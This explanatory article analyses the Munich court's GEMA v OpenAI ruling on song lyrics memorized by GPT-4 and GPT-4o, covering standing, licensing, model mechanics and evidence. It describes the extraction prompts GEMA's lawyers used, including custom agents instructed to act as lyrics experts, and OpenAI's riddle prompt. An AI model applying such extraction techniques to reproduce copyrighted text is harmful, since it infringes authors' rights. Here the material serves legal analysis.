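# GEMA v OpenAI: the Munich ruling on song lyrics memorized by ChatGPT

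## The dispute, the ruling and the background needed to follow it

*GEMA v OpenAI* is a German copyright case about song lyrics that the chatbot ChatGPT can recite. On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court of Munich I (Landgericht München I, cited as LG München I) ruled that two OpenAI companies had infringed copyright in nine German song lyrics. The claimant, GEMA, is Germany's collecting society for music, which licenses works and collects fees on behalf of many authors and publishers. GEMA complained that the lyrics were inside GPT-4 and GPT-4o, two of the language models behind ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT displayed them to anyone who asked. The court accepted both claims. The case is on appeal, so the judgment is not final.

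### The parties and the nine songs

When it filed its claim, GEMA (2024) said it had around 100,000 members in Germany, made up of composers, lyricists and music publishers, and also represented over two million rightholders in other countries. It called the claim a model action, meaning a test case on questions that go well beyond the lyrics in dispute.

The same statement names the defendants as OpenAI Ireland Ltd. and OpenAI, LLC. The published judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025; roughly, "unlawful reproduction through memorization of works in and by an AI language model"), does not name them. The Irish company has offered ChatGPT to users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) since 14 December 2023. The US company offered it to them before then, starting with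 the chatbot's launch on 30 November 2022, and offers the mobile app that people in Germany can download. GEMA calls the US company the American parent, but the court distinguished both defendants from the group's top company, which GEMA did not sue.

Neither defendant is based in Germany, but the Munich court could hear the case because European and German procedural rules let a claimant sue where the alleged wrong took place. The court applied German copyright law because GEMA sought protection for German territory.

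The claim concerned only the words of the songs, not the melodies or recordings:

| Song | Title in English | Lyricist |
|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos" | Breathless | Kristina Bach |
| "36 Grad" | 36 Degrees | Thomas Eckart, Inga Humpe, Peter Plate, Ulf Leo Sommer |
| "Bochum" | (a city in the Ruhr) | Herbert Grönemeyer |
| "Männer" | Men | Herbert Grönemeyer |
| "Über den Wolken" | Above the Clouds | Reinhard Mey |
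| "Junge" | Boy | Jan Vetter |
| "Es schneit" | It's Snowing | Rolf Zuckowski |
| "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei" | In the Christmas Bakery | Rolf Zuckowski |
| "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist" | How Lovely That You Were Born | Rolf Zuckowski |

The band 2raumwohnung performs "36 Grad", and the band Die Ärzte performs "Junge". Most of the titles are very well known in Germany. This is relevant to the case because many websites carry the lyrics of famous songs, so the web pages used to train a model may contain the same text many times.

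### From the first letter to the judgment

- **19 December 2023:** GEMA wrote to OpenAI's top company and pointed to the opt-out on its website, a declaration that nobody may use works in its repertoire for text and data mining.
- **6 November 2024:** GEMA's lawyers sent the two defendants a warning letter (*Abmahnung*), the formal demand to stop that normally comes before a German copyright claim.
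- **13 November 2024:** GEMA filed its claim in Munich.
- **30 April 2025:** OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany, while the case was running.
- **29 September 2025:** The court held its oral hearing. According to GEMA's *Europe's first AI policy lawsuit*, a statement from the same day, the judges announced that they would rule on 11 November.
- **11 November 2025:** The court gave judgment.
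- **31 July 2026:** The appeal was still pending when the German music site laut.de mentioned it in *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on GEMA's later win against the music generator Suno.

GEMA won most of what it asked for. The court barred the two companies from reproducing the nine lyrics in language models without GEMA's consent, and from reproducing them or making them available to the public in a chatbot's answers. It also ordered the companies to tell GEMA how extensively they had used the lyrics and how much revenue they had earned from them. It declared the companies liable for damages but did not set an amount, because GEMA cannot calculate its loss until it has that information. The court dismissed only GEMA's claim that ChatGPT had violated the lyricists' general right of personality by attributing garbled versions of their lyrics to them. In German law, that right protects a person's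 identity and standing.

### How a language model produces text

The opening part of the judgment's statement of facts briefly explains how language models work. German courts use this part to set out what the parties do not dispute, so GEMA and OpenAI agreed on much of the technical background. They disagreed about how to describe the result, and that disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how the models work.

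GPT stands for "generative pretrained transformer". A transformer is a type of neural network, which is made of layers of small calculating units. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, performs a calculation and passes the result on. Every connection between units has a weight, a number that determines how strongly one unit's result affects the next. Training adjusts these weights, which are also called parameters.

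A network calculates with numbers, so software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each distinct token its own whole number. In training, each token also acquires a vector, a list of numbers that places it in a space of many dimensions, where tokens with related meanings lie close together. The training algorithm determines what the dimensions stand for, without any engineer specifying it.

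In pre-training, the first and largest phase, the network processes huge amounts of text, and the algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. In a further phase, the developers train the model on selected prompts paired with ideal answers. Human reviewers also compare different answers to typical prompts and rate them for qualities such as clarity, relevance and politeness, and the developers train the model towards the answers that people prefer. The nine lyrics were in the training data for OpenAI's models. OpenAI did not dispute this, so GEMA did not have to prove it, which might have been difficult.

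When a user types a question, the software splits it into tokens and looks up a vector for each. It adds a second vector that records the token's position, because word order matters. The network then calculates how much each token should influence the reading of the others, a step called attention. For every token it computes three more vectors, the query, the key and the value. It compares queries with keys, and the resulting scores determine how much of each value vector passes to the next stage. Several of these calculations run in parallel, a small network processes the result, and the sequence repeats through many layers. As LG München I noted, nobody yet fully understands what each layer does. Researchers suspect that the early layers pick up grammar and simple patterns and the deeper ones more complex relations of meaning.

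At the end of all this the network has still not written a word. It has produced a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. In its usual form, with *z* for a token's score and *T* for a setting called temperature, it reads:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose the text so far is "36 Grad, kein" ("36 degrees, no") and only three tokens could come next, with invented scores of 5, 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the first token has a probability of about 94%. At a temperature of 2, its probability falls to about 74%, and the other two rise to 16% and 10%. A higher temperature therefore makes the text more varied and less predictable. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most probable token. Ordinary users of ChatGPT do not see this setting, but advanced users can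 change it through OpenAI's programming interface.

At any temperature above zero, the software samples the next token, meaning it picks one at random in proportion to the probabilities. In one common version, top-k sampling, it picks only from the *k* most probable tokens, which keeps out absurd continuations. The picks depend on a random number generator, which always produces the same series of numbers from the same starting value, called the seed. The software then adds the chosen token to the text, runs the whole text through the network again and picks another token, until the answer is complete.

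ChatGPT can therefore answer the same question in different ways. How much its answers vary depends heavily on how strongly the probabilities favor one token at each step. If the right token has a probability of 99.9% at every step, a 25-token passage comes out unchanged in about 98 of 100 attempts. If the probability is 90%, that falls to about 7. A system that draws each token at random according to these probabilities can thus still repeat a text almost every time, if training has pushed the probabilities of the right tokens close enough to 100%.

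### Memorization and regurgitation

Researchers say a model has memorized a specific training text if its weights allow that text to be reproduced, whether or not anyone is using the model. They use "regurgitation" for an output that repeats training text in whole or in part. GEMA relied on this distinction between memorization and regurgitation in its claim.

One exchange in evidence illustrates both regurgitation and memorization. GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for the chorus of "36 Grad", and it gave all 25 words correctly. They then asked for the first verse, and it returned a verse that is not in the song. The correct chorus is a regurgitation, and the memorization is whatever condition of the model's weights made that answer possible. The false verse is a hallucination, the usual term for output that a model has invented or got wrong. Anyone can check a regurgitation against the original,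 but a court has to infer memorization because nobody can open the model and read the chorus there.

OpenAI did not accept this pair of definitions. It argued that researchers use "memorization" only to mean that a model can generate text identical to its training text in response to certain inputs, which is the same as regurgitation. On that view, memorization is something that happens when the model answers, not a lasting state of the model.

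The undisputed part of the judgment is more cautious than either side's account. It says that "at least in individual cases" a suitable prompt leads to an answer partly identical to training text. It says this can happen because a sequence of tokens occurred in the training data in a particularly stable form or very often, for instance on many websites. It adds that research has found no way to fully prevent such answers for every kind of input.

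### Rights, exceptions and courts

The EU sets common copyright rules in directives, which require each member state to achieve a given result through its own legislation. Germany has implemented them in its Copyright Act (*Urheberrechtsgesetz*), which German judges must interpret in line with the directives. The relevant directives here are the InfoSoc Directive of 2001, which defines the main rights of authors, and the 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market, which added, among other things, a rule on text and data mining.

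Copyright protects works, and under EU law a work is its author's own intellectual creation. In its 2009 *Infopaq* judgment, the EU Court of Justice explained that a writer creates something original through the choice, order and combination of words. Single words are not protected, but a short passage can be if it shows that kind of choice. The Munich court had no doubt that all nine lyrics were works.

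The author of a work holds exclusive rights in it, so other people need permission for certain acts. One is reproduction, which means making a copy in any form (Article 2 of the InfoSoc Directive and section 16 of the German Copyright Act). Another is making the work available to the public, which means giving the public access to it at a time and place of their choice (Article 3 of the directive and section 19a of the Act). Saving a song lyric on a private hard disk is reproduction, and posting it on an open website also makes it available to the public. Authors can grant these rights to others, and collecting societies such as GEMA work with rights granted in this way.

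Legislators have also written exceptions that each permit a particular use, such as quotation, pastiche or private copying, without the author's consent. This case centres on the text and data mining exception in Article 4 of the 2019 directive and section 44b of the German Act. It permits copying for automated analysis unless the rightholder has opted out. European law has no general defence like American fair use, under which a court weighs four factors to decide whether an unlicensed use is lawful. A defendant in Germany who has performed a reserved act must therefore rely on a specific exception or the rightholder's consent.

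A regional court such as Munich's hears cases at first instance, establishing the facts and applying the law to them. The 42nd Civil Chamber, which decided this case, specialises in copyright, according to PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025). The losing side can appeal to the Munich Higher Regional Court (*Oberlandesgericht*), and a further appeal on points of law may lead to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. Other German courts may find a regional court's reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

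The EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg does not hear appeals from German courts. A national court that is unsure what an EU rule means can pause its case, send the Court a question, and then decide the case itself in light of the answer. A first-instance court may choose whether to ask, but a court of last resort generally must if the point is unclear and the case depends on it. GEMA, the claimant and eventual winner, wanted the Munich court to send questions to Luxembourg, but the judges declined because they had no doubts about how to read the EU rules. A Hungarian court had already sent its own questions in case C-250/25. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, expected the Court's answer in that case to clarify the same points of interpretation.

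## Establishing the right to sue, and GEMA's licensing aims

GEMA did not write any of the nine lyrics, so it had to show that it was entitled to sue over them before the court could consider copying. German law sets two requirements. The claimant must have *Prozessführungsbefugnis*, the authority to conduct a case in its own name, or the court rejects the claim without examining its substance. It must also have *Aktivlegitimation*, meaning that it actually holds the claim, or it loses on the merits. English-speaking lawyers would discuss both as standing. GEMA relied on the same set of contracts for both.

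### The contracts behind the claim

A composer, lyricist or publisher who joins GEMA signs a standing contract (*Berechtigungsvertrag*) that gives the society rights to administer. GEMA also signed special agreements for the nine lyrics with the lyricists and their music publishers at the end of 2024, around the time it filed its claim. According to LG München I, these agreements refer to the standing contracts and add new terms to avoid "any legal uncertainties".

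The first clause gives GEMA the exclusive right to use the lyrics, with or without music, in AI models and systems and in applications built on them. It covers training, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model for a particular purpose) and output, and expressly includes chatbots and AI search engines. The holder of an exclusive right can sue an infringer in its own name, and GEMA relied on this for its main demand, that OpenAI stop copying the lyrics. In the fifth clause the lyricists assigned GEMA their claims to information, damages and any gain that OpenAI had made at their expense without legal grounds, so GEMA could pursue those as its own claims too.

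Authors' personal rights needed a different arrangement. A German author's right to object to distortion of a work protects the author's bond with the work, so it stays with the author even after a licence, as does the general right of personality. German procedure, however, lets one person sue in their own name over another person's right (*gewillkürte Prozessstandschaft*) if the owner of the right has authorised it and the person suing has a legitimate interest of their own in the outcome, for which an economic interest is enough. In the third and fourth clauses, the lyricists authorised GEMA to seek injunctions against AI systems that distort their lyrics or publish altered versions of them. The court found that GEMA's business of taking and granting licences for the songs gave it a legitimate interest of its own.

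### OpenAI's objections and the court's answers

OpenAI challenged the contracts on almost every point. It said that GEMA had not shown an unbroken chain of rights from the lyricists to itself and had not checked that it held the rights it claimed. It also argued that the standing contracts were void because they broke the transparency rule in section 307 of the German Civil Code, which requires a party that drafts standard terms to make them clear enough for the other side to understand what it is agreeing to. It called the third and fourth clauses of the special agreements a blank authorisation whose extent the lyricists could not have known.

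The court thought the lyricists knew which distortions the clauses referred to, because they had made the agreements specifically for this dispute. These were the distortions in the ChatGPT answers that GEMA's lawyers had recorded. Every lyricist had also signed by hand.

OpenAI also disputed the agreements' wording, which says that the lyricists "transfer" (*übertragen*) exclusive rights to GEMA. In German law, an author generally cannot transfer copyright, only grant rights to use the work. OpenAI read the word as a sign that the agreements passed on rights the lyricists had already granted to somebody else. The court called the wording legally imprecise but harmless, since any informed reader would see that the agreements were meant to grant rights for AI use. GEMA is the oldest of the collecting societies, and its contracts go back to a time when authors could still transfer copyright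 outright, so they still use the old word. The judges also noted that neither side claimed the publishers had already received exclusive rights to exploit the lyrics in AI systems. If they had, the lyricists would have had no such rights left to grant GEMA in 2024.

OpenAI's next objection was that a collecting society cannot sue over personal rights. The Federal Court of Justice does recognise such a limit for rights so closely tied to a person that letting someone else sue over them would contradict their nature, as it considered in its 1989 *Emil Nolde* decision. The Munich judges saw no such contradiction where lyricists object to their names being attached to altered words. They let GEMA bring the claim but rejected it on the merits.

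OpenAI pointed out that the fifth clause assigned only claims that had already arisen, whereas GEMA also wanted a declaration of liability for future losses. In its reasons on standing, the court answered only that the lyricists had assigned the claims, and its declaration covers both past and future losses.

A claimant must also state precisely what it wants the court to forbid, so that the defendant knows what to defend and, later, what to stop doing. OpenAI complained that GEMA's request was deliberately vague because it covered use of the lyrics "partly" and in the form of "adaptations". The court accepted some vagueness as unavoidable, since listing every conceivable partial use or alteration, or bringing a new lawsuit for each variation, would have been unworkable. GEMA had also tied its request to the recorded answers, and the judges thought OpenAI could work out from them whether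 a further answer fell under the ban.

The court relied on the special agreements throughout, so the ruling does not settle whether the standing contracts alone would let GEMA sue over the use of another member's song in a language model. Collecting signatures from the nine lyricists of the nine songs was manageable, but collecting them from GEMA's roughly 100,000 members would be a much larger job.

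### The opt-out and the letter of December 2023

GEMA had already obtained rights from its members in another way, by changing its standing contract with them. It needed their authority to opt out of the text and data mining exception on their behalf, so its general assembly of 15 to 17 May 2022 amended the contract so that members would grant that authority.

GEMA's opt-out has appeared on its website since 2024, in the *Impressum*, the legal notice that German websites carry. But a program that collects web pages for training will usually find a lyric on another site, where GEMA's notice does not appear. GEMA's 2023 terms for online music therefore require licensed broadcasters and online services that make its repertoire available to declare the opt-out themselves, in machine-readable form, as GEMA's *Text and data mining* explains. GEMA also extends its own declaration to uses abroad,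 as far as foreign law recognises it.

GEMA pointed OpenAI's parent company to this opt-out in its letter of December 2023, more than ten months before the formal warning. OpenAI argued in court that GEMA had no authority to opt out, and that GEMA had added the notice to its *Impressum* only in 2024 and had not made it machine-readable. Whether the opt-out was valid is a separate question that concerns the exception itself.

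### The licence model of September 2024

GEMA wanted AI companies to pay for its members' works, and it published terms two months before it sued. In September 2024, according to GEMA's *Two components*, it became the first collecting society in the world to introduce a licensing model for generative AI. The model charges the company that runs an AI service, and then the businesses that use the music the service generates.

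| | Licence for the AI provider | Licence for later use of the music |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Any provider of generative AI services on the German market | Users who reuse and earn money from AI-generated music |
| What it covers | Pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of new songs | For example, background music or music on platforms |
| How much | 30% of the net income from the model or system, with a minimum royalty | A share at least equal to that for purely human-made works |

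The income includes subscription fees and anything else the provider earns from the output. A provider with a net income of €10 million would owe €3 million under the standard rate. A service that earns little or nothing would owe a minimum royalty based on how much output it produces, so even a free service with millions of users would owe something.

GEMA ties its licence to the generation of output, regardless of where training takes place. It justifies this with research suggesting that training data "remains embedded in the trained models". A few weeks later, it asked the Munich court to accept much the same proposition about nine lyrics. GEMA has an obvious interest in establishing this, because if training were the only use of a work, a company could train its model in a country with permissive rules and then offer it in Germany without using the work there. If the model still contains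 the work, the company brings the work into Germany too.

GEMA designed the 30% rate for AI music services, whose customers all pay for music. ChatGPT writes computer code, business letters and school essays, and people rarely subscribe to it for song lyrics. Thirty per cent of all its net income would be a very high price for lyrics, and GEMA's terms for music services are no guide to a suitable one.

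### The charge that the lawsuit was an abuse

OpenAI argued that the real purpose of the lawsuit was to force through this licence model, which it considered improper. In its account, GEMA had picked a small and minor part of its repertoire and worded its request so loosely that an injunction would reach far beyond the recorded answers. GEMA would then use the injunction to impose the model. OpenAI added that a collecting society has no genuine interest in stopping anyone from using works, since its task is to license them, and the law requires it to do so on reasonable terms. GEMA denied that it intended to impose any particular licence model.

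The defence rests on section 242 of the German Civil Code, the general duty of good faith, which prevents people from exercising a right abusively. The court agreed that the rule applies to copyright claims and that EU law contains a similar principle, but it found no abuse. A collecting society has a statutory task of managing its members' rights collectively, and the judges saw granting licences on reasonable terms and stopping unlicensed use as legitimate interests within that task. They accepted GEMA's clarification that its licence model concerns musical songs and not the lyrics in dispute. They also noted that GEMA had not offered OpenAI a licence on the terms of any particular model.

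GEMA's public statements connect its lawsuits with its licensing plans. On the day of the hearing, GEMA referred to the licensing model it had proposed the previous autumn and spoke of establishing "a duty of remuneration in the market". Music Business Worldwide's *Germany's GEMA paid out $1.3B to rightsholders in 2025, up 1.4% YoY* reports that GEMA, in its transparency report, rates AI-generated music as a "high risk" to its revenue and the judgment against OpenAI as a "high opportunity" for additional income.

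None of this makes the lawsuit abusive. Copyright lets authors refuse permission so that they can charge for it, and a society that sues an unlicensed user in the hope of selling licences is using that right in the ordinary way. The judges made much the same point in passing when they considered whether a ban would be disproportionate, noting that OpenAI could avoid it by taking a licence. OpenAI's argument about the price was stronger, because a company facing a ban negotiates from a weak position. But that argument belongs in a dispute over whether particular terms are reasonable, and no terms for the lyrics were before the court.

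### Licences and lawsuits up to December 2026

GEMA's first licence for AI training data came in July 2026 and looks quite different from the 30% model. The licensee was Klangio, a Karlsruhe company whose software turns recorded music into written notes, according to SZA (2026), the law firm that advised it. Klangio was the first customer for PLAI by GEMA, a ready-made training dataset. GEMA says the dataset contains production music and selected works from its repertoire, and that customers receive the sound files, descriptive data and rights to both the songs and the recordings in one package. GEMA intends it for tools that help musicians with tasks such as analysis and transcription without generating new music. A transcription tool does not compete with the songs used to train it, so this licence avoids the hardest part of the dispute, which is what a company should pay when its product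 might replace the people whose work it learned from.

The Swedish society STIM went further in September 2025 and licensed a company that does generate music. Desmarais (2025) reported for Euronews that the licensee was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up that lets fans and creators produce AI-generated compositions. STIM calls its licence the world's first collective AI licence for music. GEMA had published its licence terms a year earlier, but STIM had a licensee. Licensees pay fees and a share of revenue, according to CDO Magazine, and the licence covers only works whose creators have expressly opted in, according to RouteNote. Music Business Worldwide reported that STIM describes the arrangement as a test in a controlled setting with "a deliberately limited repertoire".

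*Der KI-Round-up* (Schwarzkopp, 2026), a survey of the year for the German trade magazine MusikWoche, reports that the major music companies and those just below them now have their own licence deals with some AI firms. Unlike a company with a big enough catalogue, a lyricist with a few well-known songs usually cannot negotiate alone.

Litigation has continued alongside the licensing. GEMA also sued the music generator Suno, and the Munich court ruled largely in GEMA's favour on 31 July 2026. Rath (2026), in *Klage der Gema*, reported that the decision strengthened copyright against AI music companies. The Danish collecting society Koda sued Suno in Copenhagen in November 2025.

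### Who would be paid, and how much

The practical argument for collective licensing is that the repertoire is too large for an AI company to negotiate with every lyricist whose words are on the web. Most lyricists also cannot find out whether a company has used their work, let alone afford a lawsuit in Munich. A society can offer one contract at one price and then divide the money. GEMA also argues that authors should have a continuing share, because a model's value lies in what it produces after training.

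The figures in the public debate come from organisations that would collect the licence fees. According to a study that GEMA commissioned with its French counterpart, SACEM, AI could put €950 million in music royalties at risk in Germany and France by 2028. In *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence*, CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, projects that the market for AI-generated music could approach $17 billion a year by 2028. These forecasts of possible losses and market size do not show what any author would receive.

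As a rough calculation, suppose that a provider pays GEMA the €3 million from the earlier example, and that GEMA deducts 9%, the same commission as for streaming and downloads. GEMA's *Significantly higher royalties for music creators* announced that rate for 2026, and GEMA plans to lower it to 7% in 2027. At 9%, €2.73 million would remain, or about €27 for each of GEMA's 100,000 members if they all received equal shares. Members with famous songs would presumably receive far more and most members less, and GEMA would also have to pay the foreign rightholders it represents.

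Dividing such a fund fairly is harder. A streaming service can count how often people play a song, but a newly generated song comes with no list of the works that influenced it, because a model adjusts the same weights in response to everything it trains on. STIM relies on software from a company called Sureel, which it says can trace each output back to human-made works. That would solve much of the problem if it works reliably, but music publishers are still testing it. In the summer of 2026, IMPEL and IMPF, two organisations of independent music publishers, announced a trial in a closed system to see whether Sureel's software can establish after the fact which music is in a model's training data. Payments for recited lyrics are much easier to assign. If ChatGPT displays the words of "Bochum", the money should go to Herbert Grönemeyer and his publisher, and a company that logs its chatbot's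 answers could in principle count how often this happens.

Rightholders also disagree among themselves. Every recorded song involves rights in the song and rights in the recording, usually with different owners, and publishers have long complained about their share of streaming income. Schlinger (2026), in *IMPEL und IMPF machen sich für Gleichberechtigung bei KI-Vergütung stark*, reports that the publishers' organisations IMPEL and IMPF want AI licences to value the song at least as highly as the recording unless other substantial factors apply, and call this principle non-negotiable. A licence for lyrics alone would avoid this dispute because it involves no recording.

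For the developer of a general chatbot, the main objection to collective licensing is that no single society can license everything it needs. GEMA can license music, but OpenAI also trained its models on newspapers, novels, manuals and private websites, whose owners have their own representatives or none. Opt-in licences such as STIM's are fairer to authors who do not want to take part, but they cover even less of what the developer needs.

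Legislation could close some of these gaps. The Munich judges mentioned a proposal for an exception that would permit training even where memorization is unavoidable and pay authors in return, but noted that it was not law. A year later the German government supported a new right to payment from providers of generative AI, as Schwarzkopp (2026) reported on 27 November in *Bundesregierung will Suno & Co für generierte Musik zur Kasse bitten*. EU ministers had discussed copyright and AI a week earlier. GEMA's chief executive, Tobias Holzmüller, and GESAC, which represents European authors' societies, called the ministers' initiative an "important signal", according to Schlinger (2026) in *GESAC und Holzmüller werten EU-Rats-Vorstoß als „wichtiges Signal“ in Sachen KI-Regulierung*. If a right to payment came with an exception, authors would be guaranteed some money but would lose the power to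 refuse, which GEMA used against OpenAI.

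## Proving that the lyrics are in the model

After the court accepted GEMA's right to sue, GEMA had to prove that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the nine lyrics. OpenAI admitted that it had trained its models on them, but a model can learn from a text without memorizing it. GEMA's lawyers had no access to the models' weights, so they prompted ChatGPT and took screenshots of its answers.

### What GEMA's lawyers did

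They typed short questions in German. In translation:

- "What are the lyrics of [song title]?"
- "Who wrote the lyrics?"
- "What is the chorus of [song title]?"
- "Please also give me the first verse."
- "Please also give me the second verse."

These questions contained no words from the songs except their titles. The lawyers used several accounts and put the questions both to ChatGPT running on GPT-4 and to custom agents running on GPT-4o. Custom agents are versions of the chatbot that paying users can create with their own standing instructions. The lawyers told each agent that it was an "expert on song lyrics" that knew all the lyrics artists had written and could reproduce them correctly and completely.

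They also switched off web search in the agents' settings, and LG München I recorded that ChatGPT did not search online for any of the answers. With search on, ChatGPT could have fetched the lyrics from a website, so its answers would not have proved that the lyrics were in the model's weights.

GEMA filed the original lyrics as exhibit K 1, one recorded chat per song as K 2, and a side-by-side comparison of the two as K 3. Other exhibits contained more chats about all nine songs. In some of these, the lawyers asked for a song's guitar chords and, if ChatGPT gave only the chords, asked for the lyrics too.

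The judgment leaves out information that a scientist would have wanted. It does not give the number of attempts, so readers cannot tell how often ChatGPT failed or refused. It mentions no comparison with lyrics that the models had never seen. Readers also cannot tell which of the nine main chats came from GPT-4 and which from GPT-4o, although the court found the lyrics in both models.

### From the answers to the weights

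German judges weigh evidence freely and decide whether it convinces them (section 286 of the Code of Civil Procedure). GEMA invoked the *Anscheinsbeweis*, or prima facie proof, which lets a court presume a fact that typically follows from other proven facts. GEMA argued that if someone feeds a text into a system and the system later returns it, the system has typically stored it. It added that only OpenAI could look inside its models. OpenAI replied that experience supports no such rule for language models, and that it had already explained in detail how its models work.

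Comparing the lyrics with the answers convinced the judges directly, so they did not need the presumption. They relied on research for the method. They said a comparison can establish memorization if the training text is known, the prompts are simple, and the matching text is long enough.

They then ruled out the other places the words could have come from. Nobody disputed that the lyrics were in the training data. ChatGPT had produced clearly recognizable lyrics in response to very simple questions, so the person asking had not supplied them. The texts were also too long and complex for ChatGPT to have produced them by chance. Web search was off, so they concluded that the lyrics had come from the model itself.

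On whether the model could have produced the lyrics by chance, the judges cited *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2025), an essay by a computer scientist and a law professor. It describes regurgitation as a symptom of memorization that took place during training. A model may have memorized a text and still not regurgitate it, because developers can block such answers. *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a Wolters Kluwer blog post critical of the ruling, reports that ChatGPT no longer gave out the lyrics, even when asked to translate the passages of the judgment that quote them. That may be due to a filter or a newer model, so it is weak evidence of what the weights of GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained when GEMA tested them.

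### How unlikely is a coincidence?

The court gave no figures for chance, but the 25-word chorus of "36 Grad" allows a simple illustration. ChatGPT returned all 25 words correctly. The probability of that is the product of the probabilities of each word, given the words before it:

P(chorus) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₂₅

Suppose a model has learned German but not this song, and gives the right word a probability of 0.1 at every step. The probability of the whole 25-word chorus is 0.1²⁵, or 10⁻²⁵. Now suppose that training has raised each word's probability to 0.99. The probability of the chorus is then 0.99²⁵, or about 0.78, so the model reproduces it correctly in roughly three of four attempts. These probabilities are invented, and real models work with tokens rather than whole words.

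The number of attempts is missing, but the same calculation helps estimate how weakly the model could have memorized the chorus if GEMA's lawyers had tried many times and kept only the best answers.

| Probability of each right word | Probability of the whole chorus | Average number of attempts for one success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10⁻²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 0.5 | 0.000003% | about 34 million |
| 0.8 | 0.4% | about 265 |
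| 0.9 | 7% | about 14 |
| 0.99 | 78% | 1 or 2 |

With enough attempts, a tester could get the chorus out of a model that gives each right word a probability of 0.8, but no number of attempts would get it out of a model that had only learned German in general. Without a count of the attempts, it is unclear how firmly the models had memorized the chorus, but chance is still not a believable explanation.

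The argument is weaker for shorter or more repetitive passages. The shortest one the court relied on is 15 words from "Männer", in which every line begins with the title word. The question had already supplied that word, so its four appearances can reasonably be counted as certain. If each of the other 11 words has a probability of 0.1, the probability of the whole passage is 10⁻¹¹, or one in a hundred billion. The court's conclusion still holds for this passage, but it would not hold for a stock phrase of four or five words, which a model might produce because many people have written it.

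### OpenAI's objections

OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked the answers by trying its prompts several times and by creating the lyrics experts, which pushed the model off its "neutral" course. It also said the answers were inconsistent and nearly all of them were hallucinations rather than regurgitations.

To show how a user can make a chatbot produce almost anything, OpenAI gave the court a riddle that asked ChatGPT to solve 13 small tasks, each with a one-word answer, and string the answers together. The tasks included finding another word for "without breath" (*atemlos*), multiplying six by six, giving the surname of Manuel, Germany's goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup (Neuer, which also means "new"), and abbreviating the Bank for International Settlements (*bis*, which is German for "until"). The answers formed a 13-word line that mixed the opening of the chorus of "Atemlos" with words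 from "36 Grad".

The judges thought that this example helped GEMA. OpenAI had needed a long series of clues, which led away from the meaning of the songs, to get 13 words, while GEMA had got far more with a few plain questions. Each clue in the riddle practically dictates one word, so a model that had never seen either song could have solved it. The question "What is the chorus of 36 Grad?" supplies only the two words of the title, so the rest of the chorus must come from somewhere other than the question.

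Cooper and Grimmelmann discuss a similar argument by the economist Tyler Cowen, who joked that a toothpick infringes copyright too, because anyone who measures the right part of it precisely enough and converts the length into letters can read a newspaper article from it. But the article is then in the measuring instructions, just as the song lines are in OpenAI's clues.

*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) raises a more serious version of the objection. It points out that researchers infer memorization from deliberate attempts to extract text, which often give the model a lot of help. One study prompted a model with passages from *The Great Gatsby* to obtain more of the novel. In the English case over the image generator Stable Diffusion, Getty Images used prompts that imitated the exact wording and structure of its own captions. This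 criticism has less force against GEMA's test, because GEMA's lawyers did not give the model any line of the lyrics to continue.

The judges called the prompts "very simple" but did not separately discuss the agents' standing instruction to act as experts on lyrics, which is a gap in their reasoning. The blog post in *Copyright in Formaldehyde* emphasizes this instruction, describing the GPT-4o answers as the product of "engineered conditions" that ordinary users would not meet. That matters for how often the public sees such answers, but it is a poor argument against memorization. The instruction contains no lyrics, so it can make a chatbot more likely to recite lyrics it has memorized, but it cannot supply the words of "Bochum". It may even have hurt GEMA's case, because a chatbot told that it knows every song completely may be more likely to invent a verse when it might otherwise have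 said that it did not know the song.

OpenAI was right that the answers were unreliable, since all nine contained changes to the lyrics. The court replied that the originals were still clearly recognizable, and it could point to further chats for every song. Förster (2026), in *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, a set of lecture slides on the ruling, reports a related criticism by the legal scholar Peukert, who argues that the output is not fixed before the model generates it. This is not a very strong objection to the proof, because repeated outputs can show that the lyrics are in the model even if no single output is predictable, just as a long enough run of sixes shows that a die is loaded.

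### Parts of four songs

For five of the songs, ChatGPT returned so much of the text that the court had no doubt about the match. These were "Atemlos", "Bochum", "Junge", "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei" and "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist". For the other four, the court relied on much less text. The word counts below cover the passages as the judgment prints them.

| Song | What ChatGPT returned correctly | Words |
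|---|---|---|
| "36 Grad" | The chorus | 25 |
| "Männer" | The first four lines of the first verse | 15 |
| "Über den Wolken" | The first verse and the chorus | 74 |
| "Es schneit" | The chorus, with different punctuation | 34 |

In all four cases, ChatGPT added invented text. In "Es schneit" it gave the chorus three times and spelled the last word differently each time, as *gehn*, *gehen* and *geh'n*. The three choruses are not fully independent evidence that the lyrics are in the model, because the model generates each new token based on its earlier text and can copy from it.

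Andres Guadamuz, an intellectual property scholar, called ChatGPT's answers "decidedly underwhelming" in TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, but he accepted that they reproduced parts of the songs.

When the court explained why the text and data mining exception did not apply, it said that the model had taken the lyrics "completely" into its parameters, without distinguishing between the nine songs. Its definition of memorization also requires the model to take in the training data completely. Cooper and Grimmelmann, whom the court cites, require only an exact or nearly exact copy of "a substantial portion" of a text. Lemley and Cooper (2026) similarly write in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that a long verbatim passage extracted from a book shows that "at least those portions" are in the model.

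On the published evidence, the finding for these four songs should have gone no further. A correct chorus is good evidence that the model has memorized the chorus, but weak evidence that it has memorized the second verse, especially when the same chat contains an invented verse.

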